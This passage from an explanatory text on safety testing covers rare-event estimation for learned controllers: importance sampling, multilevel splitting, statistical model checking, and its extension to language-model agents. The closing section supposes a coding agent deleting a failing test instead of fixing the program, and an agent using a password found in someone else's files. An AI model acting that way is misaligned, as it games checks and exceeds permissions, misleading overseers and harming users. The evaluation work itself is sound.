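The ideal proposal is g*(x) = m(x)z(x)/p, which draws only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Every test then ends in an unsafe action and has weight p, so the variance is zero and a single test gives the exact answer. Testers can't use this proposal directly, because its formula contains p, the number they want to estimate, and drawing from it requires knowing in advance which tests will fail. Practical methods approximate it instead.

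### Choosing the contexts

Suppose the testers of the hypothetical car can choose the context, while the network still chooses its own action. Each run's weight is how often its context occurs in use divided by how often the testers draw it. The testers want a relative standard error of 10%.

| How often testers draw a clear road, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian | What they record | Tests needed |
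|---|---|---|
| 98.9%, 1%, 0.1% (as in use) | Whether the action was unsafe | 4.5 million |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | Whether the action was unsafe | 4.1 million |
| 80.4%, 8.1%, 11.5% | Whether the action was unsafe | 313,000 |
| 98.9%, 1%, 0.1% (as in use) | The network's probability of an unsafe action | 83,000 |

Drawing hidden pedestrians 90% of the time saves hardly any tests, even though they account for 91% of p, because an unsafe action on a clear road now has a weight of about 20. Among 4.1 million tests, about 205,000 take place on a clear road, and the expected number of unsafe actions in them is 0.2. Most sets of tests will contain no unsafe action on a clear road, but when one occurs, it raises the estimate by more than a fifth. Clear roads contribute less than 5% of p but about 99% of the variance. Drawing every context exactly in proportion to its share of the unsafe actions would take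 4.5 million tests, the same as random testing.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derived the best proposal for testers who control only the starting conditions. It draws each context in proportion to

μ(c) × √π(U(c)|c)

The square root appears because a yes-or-no result with a small probability f has a standard deviation of about √f. The formula assigns more tests to contexts that are common or whose results vary a lot. For the car, it gives the third row of the table. Four tests in five still take place on a clear road, but hidden pedestrians appear about 115 times as often as they do in actual use. This reduces the required number of tests by a factor of about 15.

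The formula requires the unsafe-action probability in each context, which testers don't know at the start, but a rough guess still helps. Uesato and colleagues note that errors in the guess make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate, as long as the guess is never zero where failures can occur.

### Reading the probabilities from the network

Unlike most systems, a stochastic policy gives the probability of each action in its last layer, so testers can add up the probabilities of the unsafe actions instead of counting how often one is sampled. Each hidden pedestrian then adds 0.02 to the total, rather than adding 1 in one case out of 50. The only remaining source of error is random variation in the number of hidden pedestrians. About 83 appear in 83,000 tests, and a count of that size typically varies by about 11%.

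The shortcut also makes the 5%, 5%, 90% proposal accurate. After weighting, each reading lies between 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.22 × 10⁻⁵, so a single test has a relative error of about 3%. Without the shortcut, the proposal was poor because the network's random choice added noise that the testers did not control. With only three contexts, an engineer would just read the three probabilities and combine them, but the method becomes useful when a simulator can generate millions of different scenes.

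Reading the last layer removes only the network's own randomness. The 83,000 figure is based on a reading that already includes the effect of sensor noise. With the camera that misses the pedestrian's feet 2% of the time, a single reading is either 0.001 or 0.95, depending on whether the feet are in the picture, and the number of tests rises to about 3.7 million. For a deterministic network, the reading is always 0 or 1, so this method saves no tests. Testers can recover some of the saving by including the sensor noise in the proposal, for example by hiding the feet more often and reducing the weight to match.

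### Learning a proposal

A real simulator has too many contexts for anyone to choose their frequencies by hand. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the tests themselves. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe a round of the method in four steps:

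1. Simulate a batch of runs using the current proposal and calculate their weights.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
3. Set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of the runs, say the worst 10%, have passed.
4. Adjust the proposal to make those runs more likely, counting each by its weight.

The threshold might be "within eight metres of the pedestrian" in the first round and "within five metres" in the next. It stops changing once it reaches actual failure, and the testers then calculate p̂ from the runs and their weights.

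The fourth step moves the proposal closer to the ideal one, g*. This can be a mistake if the testers control only the contexts, because the method would then draw each context in proportion to its share of the failures. For the invented car, that saves no runs compared with random testing. The proposal therefore also has to cover the other random events in a run, including sensor noise and the policy's own choices.

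This is difficult for long runs. A simulated approach to a crossing may last 100 steps, with new sensor noise at each one. The simplest proposals use the same altered noise at every step, although an error matters much more at ten metres from the pedestrian than at 80. Corso and colleagues and, later, Delecki and colleagues trained small neural networks that choose the noise according to the current state. Delecki and colleagues write d(x|s) for the real probability of a disturbance x, such as a sensor error or a gust, in state s. If g(x|s) is its probability under the proposal, the weight of a whole run is

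w = [d(x₁|s₁)/g(x₁|s₁)] × [d(x₂|s₂)/g(x₂|s₂)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T)/g(x_T|s_T)]

The simulator's physics affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, so the testers don't need its equations. The same scheme covers a stochastic policy if they treat its random draw as one more disturbance.

Delecki and colleagues keep a fixed number of runs and update them in rounds. In each round, they simulate a new run for every one they hold. The probability that the new run replaces the old one depends on the ratio of their weights. Near misses also get some weight, because early rounds may produce no failures. They then train the network to make the retained runs more likely. After the last round, they estimate the failure probability from all simulated runs, including the rejected ones, but count only actual failures.

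### Multilevel splitting

Another approach leaves the probabilities as they are and copies promising runs. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces this idea, multilevel splitting, back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) sets out the adaptive version. The testers simulate a population of runs, choose a threshold from the observed scores and discard the runs below it. They copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size, then vary the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold. They repeat this until the threshold reaches failure. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

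p̂ = p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂_K

If a tenth of the runs are kept in each of five rounds, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. With 4,500 runs per round, or 22,500 in total, the relative error would be about 10%, whereas random testing would need 10 million runs. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but copies resemble one another, so the same accuracy takes more runs, and varying the copies takes further simulations. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that splitting handles long runs better than many other methods do, but they consider it impractical for simulators that take a noticeable time per run.

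The testers also need a score that rises before the failure happens. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial contracts, uses a function that tracks a process's progress towards the rare event. Distance works well as a score for a collision, but a single braking decision may have no such measure because the network either brakes or doesn't. The network's probability of not braking could serve as the score if the testers can read it.

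### Narrow error bars around wrong answers

A proposal can leave out a whole kind of failure. Suppose the testers of the invented car draw clear and wet roads equally often, never draw a hidden pedestrian, and read the probabilities from the network. Every weighted result is either 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ or 2.00 × 10⁻⁶. After 100 tests they would report an unsafe-action probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error below 0.1%. The true value is eleven times higher. The testers could check whether the weights average 1, as they should. Here they average 0.999, and random variation would hide that gap even after several hundred thousand tests.

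Corso and colleagues saw this happen with a pendulum that can fall left or right while a controller tries to keep it upright against random forces. When they trained a single proposal, the estimate was 51% too low on average and varied by only 2 percentage points across ten repetitions. The proposal had usually found one direction and missed the other. With two proposals, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell to 4%. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also combines several proposals and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. Extra proposals help only if at least one reaches the missing failures.

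Testers can also draw a fixed share of their tests from the real distribution, which is called defensive importance sampling. If one in ten of the invented car's tests came from the real distribution, a hidden pedestrian would appear about once in 10,000 tests, with a weight of 10. The estimate would then be right on average, but a team that stopped after 100 tests would still almost certainly miss the pedestrians. Defensive sampling did not help in Corso and colleagues' pendulum experiments, possibly because none of the runs from the real distribution failed.

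Long runs create a different problem. If each step of a run is 1.1 times as likely in use as under the proposal, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such runs can outweigh all the others. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls this the "curse of the horizon". Engineers measure it with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when one run has all the weight. According to *ProxPI* (2026), it corresponds to n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. If the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, the effective sample size after 100 steps is still 37% of the number of runs. With ratios of 1.3 or 0.7, it is 1/5,500 of the number of runs, so 50,000 runs are equivalent to about nine. A value calculated from the tests can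 look large enough only because the tests haven't yet produced any of the runs with very large weights.

Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking experiment shows how far off an estimate from a poor proposal can be. The simulated car relies on an obstacle detector that is right more than 90% of the time, and 10,000 random runs produced no crash. They first tried a crude proposal in which the detector missed the car ahead half the time, whatever the distance. It caused 77 crashes in 100 runs and gave a crash probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error less than a fifth of that. With 1,000 runs, the estimate rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Their learned proposal caused only 52 crashes in 100 runs, but its estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than 30 orders of magnitude above the crude proposal's 100-run estimate.

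The crude proposal made the detector miss cars far ahead, which does no harm but reduces the run's weight because each such miss is unlikely in real use. The learned proposal left the detector almost unchanged at long range and made it worse only as the cars drew close. To train it, Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the weights to the power 0.1, which kept a few heavily weighted runs from dominating the learning. They then used the full weights for the final estimate.

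Even the better estimate has a standard error of 76%, and no one can run enough random tests to check it. It also assumes that, in a given situation, the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next. A real detector that overlooks a car in one image will probably overlook it in the next, so the true crash probability could be far higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Comparisons with random testing

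Delecki and colleagues chose failures common enough for random testing to provide a reference value. They gave each method 50,000 runs, repeated this ten times, and recorded the average size of the error as a fraction of that value.

| System | Steps per run | Failure probability | Random testing | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues' method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
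| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The new method was the most accurate on all four systems. Cross-entropy was worse than random testing on the F-16, where it used one distribution of disturbances for all 200 steps. The state-dependent method learned to wait until just before the aircraft began to pull up, then increased the error in the measured roll angle, which delayed the manoeuvre.

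The 6% error for the pendulum is about as small as this experiment could measure. Delecki and colleagues took their reference values from 10 million random runs, which would contain about 196 pendulum failures, so the reference value has an error of around 7%. The experiment is also weaker evidence about learned policies than about unusual disturbances, because the controllers of the pendulum, the car and the F-16 all follow hand-written rules.

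Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested two learned policies. One drove a simulated car around a track, where touching a wall was a failure, and the other kept a simulated humanoid standing. The humanoid typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so there were too few falls to learn from. The researchers instead trained a second network on records of earlier versions from the same training, which had fallen much more often. This network predicted the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they repeatedly drew a batch of conditions at random and tested the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. To estimate the failure probability, they drew conditions at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure.

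| Task | Random testing (episodes) | With the predictor (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of repetitions. This standard is loose but enough to tell a good policy from a bad one. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have selected with random testing.

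The method assumes that the final policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor may choose tests that are less likely to reveal it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to robots. They trained a network to rank situations by risk and used it to choose training data and then tests. From about 120,000 simulated runs of a four-legged robot, they estimated that training on the chosen data reduced the failure rate from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. The same number of random runs would have produced about 43 failures before this training and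 18 after, so random testing would also have allowed a rough comparison.

He and colleagues had only 50 trials with a real robot arm, which had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). The 50 weights had an effective sample size of 12.44. They acknowledge that the intervals leave out any uncertainty in the risk network. That network also determines when the robot switches to its specially trained policy. A danger that the network fails to detect may therefore be missing from the training data, trigger no switch and rarely appear in the tests.

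### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Uesato and colleagues' predictor reduced the work of finding a failure 198-fold for the driving policy and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. It reduced the work of estimating the failure probability only 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

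In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) separate three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the likeliest failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They argue that a good method for the third task also achieves the first two, because it has to collect a representative set of failures along the way. A method that does either of the first two doesn't necessarily do the third. Their method fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next tests where the model is uncertain, at the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and where failures are likely. They applied it to a neural network that detects runways from camera images, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. For deterministic systems, the final estimate comes from the fitted model, so it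 leaves out any failure region the model has missed.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) only searches for failures in a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, a car cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. None of the 2,000 random runs produced a collision. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to choose harmful noise, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generator on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused them in 3.1%.

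Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. The generator's collisions needed much more likely noise than the adversary's, which nearly all followed one pattern, so the generator found the more realistic failures despite its lower percentage. Four of the generator's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could have reacted, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They did not estimate the probability of a collision. By the rule of three, their random runs show only that it is below 0.15% per run, at 95% confidence and under the assumed noise. An engineer repairing the planner may still learn more from those five collisions than from this bound.

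### Confidence bounds for weighted tests

The exact bound for random tests does not apply to importance sampling, because the results are no longer simple counts. The usual substitute is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error, which can be much too low if the heaviest failures have not yet appeared. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that holds for any finite number of independent tests:

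p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results, β is the permitted chance that the bound is too low, and W is the largest possible weight. To keep W finite, the testers mix the two distributions, drawing a share α of the tests from one concentrated on likely failures and the rest from the real one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α).

Dietrich and colleagues tried the bound on a simulated quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million tests and β set to one in a million, their bound was 0.0138, while random testing gave 0.0143. In a second example, where one car brakes behind another, running ten times as many tests brought their bound about ten times closer to the true failure probability, but brought the random-testing bound only about three times closer.

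Both systems fail roughly once in 100 runs. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound requires many more tests. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/n, even if no test fails, whereas the rule of three gives 3/n. Showing that a probability is below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 8.6 billion weighted tests, compared with 3 billion random ones without a failure. For the invented car, the best choice of contexts gives an estimate with a 10% standard error after 313,000 tests. If half the tests came from each distribution, the guarantee would need 7.8 million, 25 times as many, just to bring its last term down to a tenth of p.

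## What does statistical model checking add?

The tests described so far mostly count single unsafe actions or simple outcomes such as collisions, which is not enough for UCAs that concern timing. Statistical model checking, which Tsuji and colleagues used for their level crossing, handles these UCAs by checking whole simulated runs against a precisely written property.

Statistical model checking needs an executable model whose random choices have definite probabilities, a property written in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order and timing of events), and a statistical procedure that draws a conclusion from the results. For a learned Autobrake, the model would contain the aircraft, the runway, the sensors and the frozen network. Each run counts as 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it does not. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that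 the model only has to be executable, so engineers can check systems that are too large for exact calculation or even have infinitely many states.

### The four types of UCA as formulas

A simulation has to end, so each formula needs a time limit. The formulas below assume ten steps a second and a crew that arms Autobrake before landing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Autobrake is giving the brake command |
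| t | The aircraft is making a normal takeoff |
| r | The aircraft is in its landing roll with Autobrake armed, and is still faster than taxi speed |
| ¬, ∧, ∨, → | Not, and, or, if … then |
| X φ | φ is true at the next step |
| G[T] φ | φ is true at every step from now until T steps ahead |
| F[d] φ | φ is true at some step from now until d steps ahead |
| φ U[R] ψ | ψ becomes true within R steps, and φ is true at every step before that |

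T is the number of steps to check, R is the length of the longest landing roll, and d is the permitted delay, say 20 steps. ¬r ∧ X r is true at the last step before touchdown.

| Type of UCA | Formula that a safe run satisfies | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | G[T]((¬r ∧ X r) → X(r U[R] (r ∧ b))) | Autobrake brakes at least once in every landing roll |
| Provided | G[T](t → ¬b) | Autobrake never brakes during a normal takeoff |
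| Too late | G[T]((¬r ∧ X r) → X F[d] b) | Autobrake brakes within d steps of every touchdown |
| Stopped too soon | G[T]((r ∧ b) → X(b ∨ ¬r)) | Once Autobrake brakes, it continues until taxi speed |

These formulas adapt the rules in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* and add time limits. The paper's rule for "too late" requires the command at the first step of the context, which is too strict for a brake that may take two seconds.

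Translating a UCA into logic is easy to get wrong. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) gave rules for doing it automatically, and *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* found faults in earlier rules. One rule for "too late" rejected a run in which the controller gave the command immediately and kept giving it. "Not provided" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the controller must give the command at every step of the context or only once. The replacement rule for "too early" checks only the last step before the context begins, so it would miss a brake command that came two seconds before touchdown and then stopped.

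A small change to a formula can greatly change the result. Suppose a version of the Autobrake network decides independently at each step of a 30-second landing roll, braking with probability 0.98. It violates the "stopped too soon" formula on 99.8% of landings, because a single missed step is enough. If engineers allow gaps of up to two steps by ending the formula with X F[2](b ∨ ¬r) instead, the figure falls to about 0.2%. They have to decide from the physics of the brakes which formula describes the hazard.

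The formulas can also overlap. A landing where Autobrake never brakes violates both "not provided" and "too late", so adding the two totals would count it twice.

Statistical model checking estimates a probability per run, v, rather than the per-decision probability p. Engineers therefore don't have to guess how decisions depend on one another, because each simulated run already includes that dependence.

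### Estimating the probability

Statistical model checkers work in two modes. In the first, they estimate v to within a chosen error ε, with a chosen probability δ of missing by more. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) takes the number of runs from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about n = 18,400 runs. The same runs can be used for all four formulas, but keeping the total chance of any estimate being off by more than 0.01 at 5% means using δ = 0.0125 for each formula, which raises n to about 25,400.

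An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an event with a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ raises n to about 1.8 × 10¹². The formula requires so many runs because it must hold for every possible v, including one half, where results vary most. If v is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 85 million runs would give the same precision. A team that expects rare failures should therefore use the exact binomial bound, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ after 18,400 runs without a violation, about 60 times tighter than 0.01.

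Better sampling helps a little. *STMC* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses stratified sampling, which divides the range of random inputs into parts and draws from each. With many parts, the tool needed less than a third as many runs on average. It also handled systems with up to 10¹⁴ states.

### Wald's sequential test

In the second mode, the team only wants to know whether v is below a limit, such as 0.001. Reliably telling 0.00099 from 0.00101 would take too many runs to be practical, so the team also chooses an indifference region in which it will accept either answer. Suppose the region extends from v₀ = 0.0005 to v₁ = 0.001. The team wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a controller whose v equals v₀ (α) and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose v equals v₁ (β).

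The statistician Abraham Wald published a test for this in 1945, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) still describes it as the traditional choice. The team keeps a running total that starts at zero and changes after every run:

- after a violation, add ln(v₁/v₀), which is 0.693;
- after a run without one, add ln((1 − v₁)/(1 − v₀)), which is about −0.0005.

The total is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under v₁ than under v₀. The team stops and rejects the controller when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), or 2.94, stops and accepts it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −2.94, and otherwise runs another simulation.

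If no run violates the formula, the team accepts after 5,885 runs. Each violation adds about 1,385 runs. Five violations in the first 1,000 runs lead to rejection.

A test with a fixed size would need about 31,400 runs, with up to 22 violations allowed, to achieve the same two error rates. Wald's approximate formulas give these averages for the sequential test:

| True value of v | Average number of runs | Usual result |
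|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 6,000 | Accept |
| 0.0005 | 17,000 | Accept |
| 0.0007 | 25,000 | Either |
| 0.001 | 14,000 | Reject |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | Reject |

*SReach* (2014) notes that no other sequential test needs fewer runs on average, which holds when v is at either edge of the indifference region. When v is inside the region, the test can take many runs, and the number of runs has no fixed maximum.

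Wald's stopping limits are approximate, so the error rates can differ slightly from those the team asked for. Legay and Delahaye give an example with intended rates of 20% and 10%. The theory guarantees only that the actual rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%, but in 10,000 simulated tests they were 17.5% and 8.2%.

The test also avoids the problem with extending the drone trials after a failure. Under Wald's rule, the team may look at the results after every run, because α and β already allow for that. The rule doesn't cover retraining, so the total has to restart from zero afterward. It also doesn't help with a fixed set of recordings, such as 500 past landings, because engineers can check the formulas against the recordings but can't request another run when the result is unclear.

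### A neural network inside the model

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes deep statistical model checking, a version of the method for learned controllers developed by Gros and colleagues. It starts with a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action but leaves the choice of action open. At each step, the checker passes the current state to the network, takes the action it returns and draws the next state at random from the model's probabilities. The checker uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size hardly matters.

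Gros and colleagues tried this on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car drives across a grid to a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine changes in velocity, and with probability 0.2 the road is slippery and the velocity stays the same. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The researchers estimated the chance of a crash from every square of three tracks, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

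On the smallest track it was mostly below 0.1. On the other two it was above 0.5 over large areas, although these were the networks that had earned the highest rewards in training. When the road was set to slip half the time, the tested network matched the best possible policy only near the finish.

The maps of results also exposed faults that the training records did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average reward rose slightly, but its chance of finishing from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another network, which had always started from the same line during training, had found a route around the bottom of a ring-shaped track and never learned to drive the top half. An engineer who saw only the average reward would have missed both faults. The maps show where to add training.

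The number of runs needed per square barely increased as the game grew, even though the largest version had almost 150 million states. The runs became longer, however, and there were more squares to check, so the scaling study took 158,377 processor hours in total. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because they crashed on some attempts and finished on others.

These results come from a simpler problem than a learned brake would face. The car in Racetrack knows its exact position and speed, and there is no other traffic. The networks were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the road. The same method would work for a stochastic policy if the checker drew each action from the network's probabilities. *ROVER* (2025) describes 100 runs of such a policy in the video game *Mario Kart*, checked against safety rules written in temporal logic. The policy's actions differed each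 time, even though the conditions were identical. A hundred runs are enough to reveal common violations, but even if none broke a given rule, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of violating it would be about 3%.

### Choices without probabilities

A frozen policy has a probability for each of its actions, but a model of the system may not include probabilities for what the people around the policy do. It might include the crew's option to disarm Autobrake at certain moments, but not how often they do so. Legay and Delahaye warn that ordinary statistical model checking can't handle such a model, because a simulator can't continue until something makes the choice.

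Many tools choose among the available options uniformly at random, according to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025). This can hide a serious danger. Suppose the crew have ten yes-or-no choices during a landing, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations leads to a violation. A tool that picks at random would estimate v at about 0.1%, although v is 100% under STPA's worst-case assumption.

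D'Argenio and colleagues instead sample whole strategies, meaning fixed rules for making the choices. They represent each strategy as a 32-bit number. A hash function turns this number and the current state into a choice, so a strategy always does the same thing in the same state without a stored table. The checker then estimates v for many strategies and adjusts its error rate for the number tried. Their 2025 work extends this to several goals at once, such as getting the most use from a satellite without emptying its battery.

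A safety argument needs an upper bound on v, but sampling strategies gives only a lower bound. The worst strategy sampled shows that v can be at least that high, but the checker may have missed a worse one. With 40 yes-or-no choices and one dangerous combination, a million sampled strategies would almost certainly miss it.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm that bounds the worst case from above and below. It counts which states follow each action, builds a partial model from the counts and repeatedly tightens the two bounds. An earlier method with a similar guarantee would have taken longer than the age of the universe on a system with 12 states, while the new algorithm often gave useful results within minutes. The new algorithm needs a lower limit on the smallest transition probability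 in the model, and that limit has to be tiny if the model contains rare events.

### Calculating instead of sampling

If the model is small enough, engineers can calculate v without simulating anything. Gross and Spieker did this for stochastic policies. Their program starts from the initial state and adds every state that the policy could reach. It then weights the transitions by the policy's action probabilities and passes the result to Storm, which calculates the probability that the property holds. The number of states caused difficulty, but a network with 1,024 neurons per layer did not, because the program only has to query it.

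| Game | States, likeliest action only | States, all actions | Time, likeliest action only | Time, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (reaching the far side) | 123 | 496 | 2.5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 seconds | 1,313 seconds |
| Avoidance | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 seconds | 1,325 seconds |

A stochastic policy can reach more states because it sometimes takes unlikely actions. In Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, this multiplied the number of states by 25.

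The answers have no sampling error, and the probability of a rare event takes no longer to calculate than that of a common one. In Avoidance, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84. When Gross and Spieker left out the policy and allowed any action, the worst-case probability was 1, which shows how much information is lost by assuming a network could do anything. But the method requires a finite list of states and actions and a policy without memory. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so an engineer would have to round them, and the answer would then apply to the rounded model.

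Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by bounding a network's behaviour over whole regions. Their networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. There is one network for each of nine previous advisories, and each has four continuous inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. The researchers divide the inputs into small cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in a cell. They then calculate an upper bound on the probability of a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically:

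P(k) = largest value, over the advisories a possible in cell k, of [sum over outcomes i of pᵢ × (largest P(k′) among the cells k′ that outcome i could lead to)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a particular acceleration by each aircraft. The calculation assumes the worst advisory and the worst position in each cell, so the true probability can't be higher than the calculated one under the same model of the aircraft.

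These assumptions make the bound loose if the cells are large. In a simplified version, the researchers fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and bounded the probability 40 seconds before the two aircraft would be within 500 feet horizontally.

| Cells | Computing time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 seconds | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 0.0305 |
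| 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 0.0268 |

The networks are the same in every row, so at least 97% of the first bound came from the method. The bound was 0.0605 for the full problem, after about ten days on nine processor cores, and 0.0473 for aircraft in level flight. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations from each of various starting points. Their bounds were higher than the simulated results, as they should be, but close to them. Their model is deliberately pessimistic, with pilots who accelerate in the opposite direction to an advisory 20% of the time.

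A bound of 6% is far above the rates aviation requires, although it applies only once two aircraft have met. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules out controllers that work from camera images. A stochastic policy would be even harder to handle, because every action would be possible in every cell and the calculation would again assume that the network could take any action. The tool would have to bound the probability of each action instead. Gross and Spieker cite work by Bacci and Parker that does this, but report that it scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

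### Rare events and wrong models

Simulation is therefore the only practical choice for most learned controllers, and temporal logic doesn't make rare failures easier to find. If the team in the Wald example made both of its limits a million times smaller, to test for a violation rate below 10⁻⁹, acceptance would take at least 5.9 billion runs instead of 5,885. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a violation rate, but its weighted results don't fit Wald's test, which counts every violation equally.

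The guarantees also hold only for the model. Mazouni and colleagues note that deep statistical model checking requires someone to write a formal, executable model of the whole decision problem. Suppose the simulator for the invented car hides a pedestrian's feet in 2% of images, but the real camera misses them in 4%. The true probability of failing to brake for a hidden pedestrian is then 0.039. After 18,400 simulated encounters, the team would report 0.020, with a 95% interval from about 0.018 to 0.022. A million more simulations would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on 0.020.

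## Can the same be done for language models?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those scores. If a developer connects the model to tools, some of the text becomes commands, such as to run a program or send an email. The model is then a stochastic policy in the same sense as a learned brake. The context c is the prompt and the state of the task, including the files the model can access and the results of earlier commands.

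A setting called the temperature controls part of the randomness. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails a test, and its next token determines whether it repairs the program or deletes the test. If the probability of deletion is 1% at temperature T = 1, it is about 9% at T = 2 and 0.01% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the agent always takes the most likely token, so it never deletes the test in this context, though it may after a slightly different prompt. An unsafe-action rate therefore applies only to the temperature at which engineers measured it.

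### Writing down the unsafe set

The invented car had three options at each decision, but a command of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10¹⁴¹ forms. The model gives a probability for any one of them, but nobody can list all the unsafe ones and add up their probabilities, because too many different commands delete the same file. Engineers therefore need a program, or another model, that recognises an unsafe action after the agent has produced it.

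Whether an action is unsafe also depends on facts that are hard to record. Deleting a folder of temporary copies is harmless, but deleting a folder that holds a customer's only records is disastrous. Using a password is fine if the user supplied it for the task, but not if the agent found it in someone else's files. The context therefore has to include what the user has permitted, which users often leave unstated.

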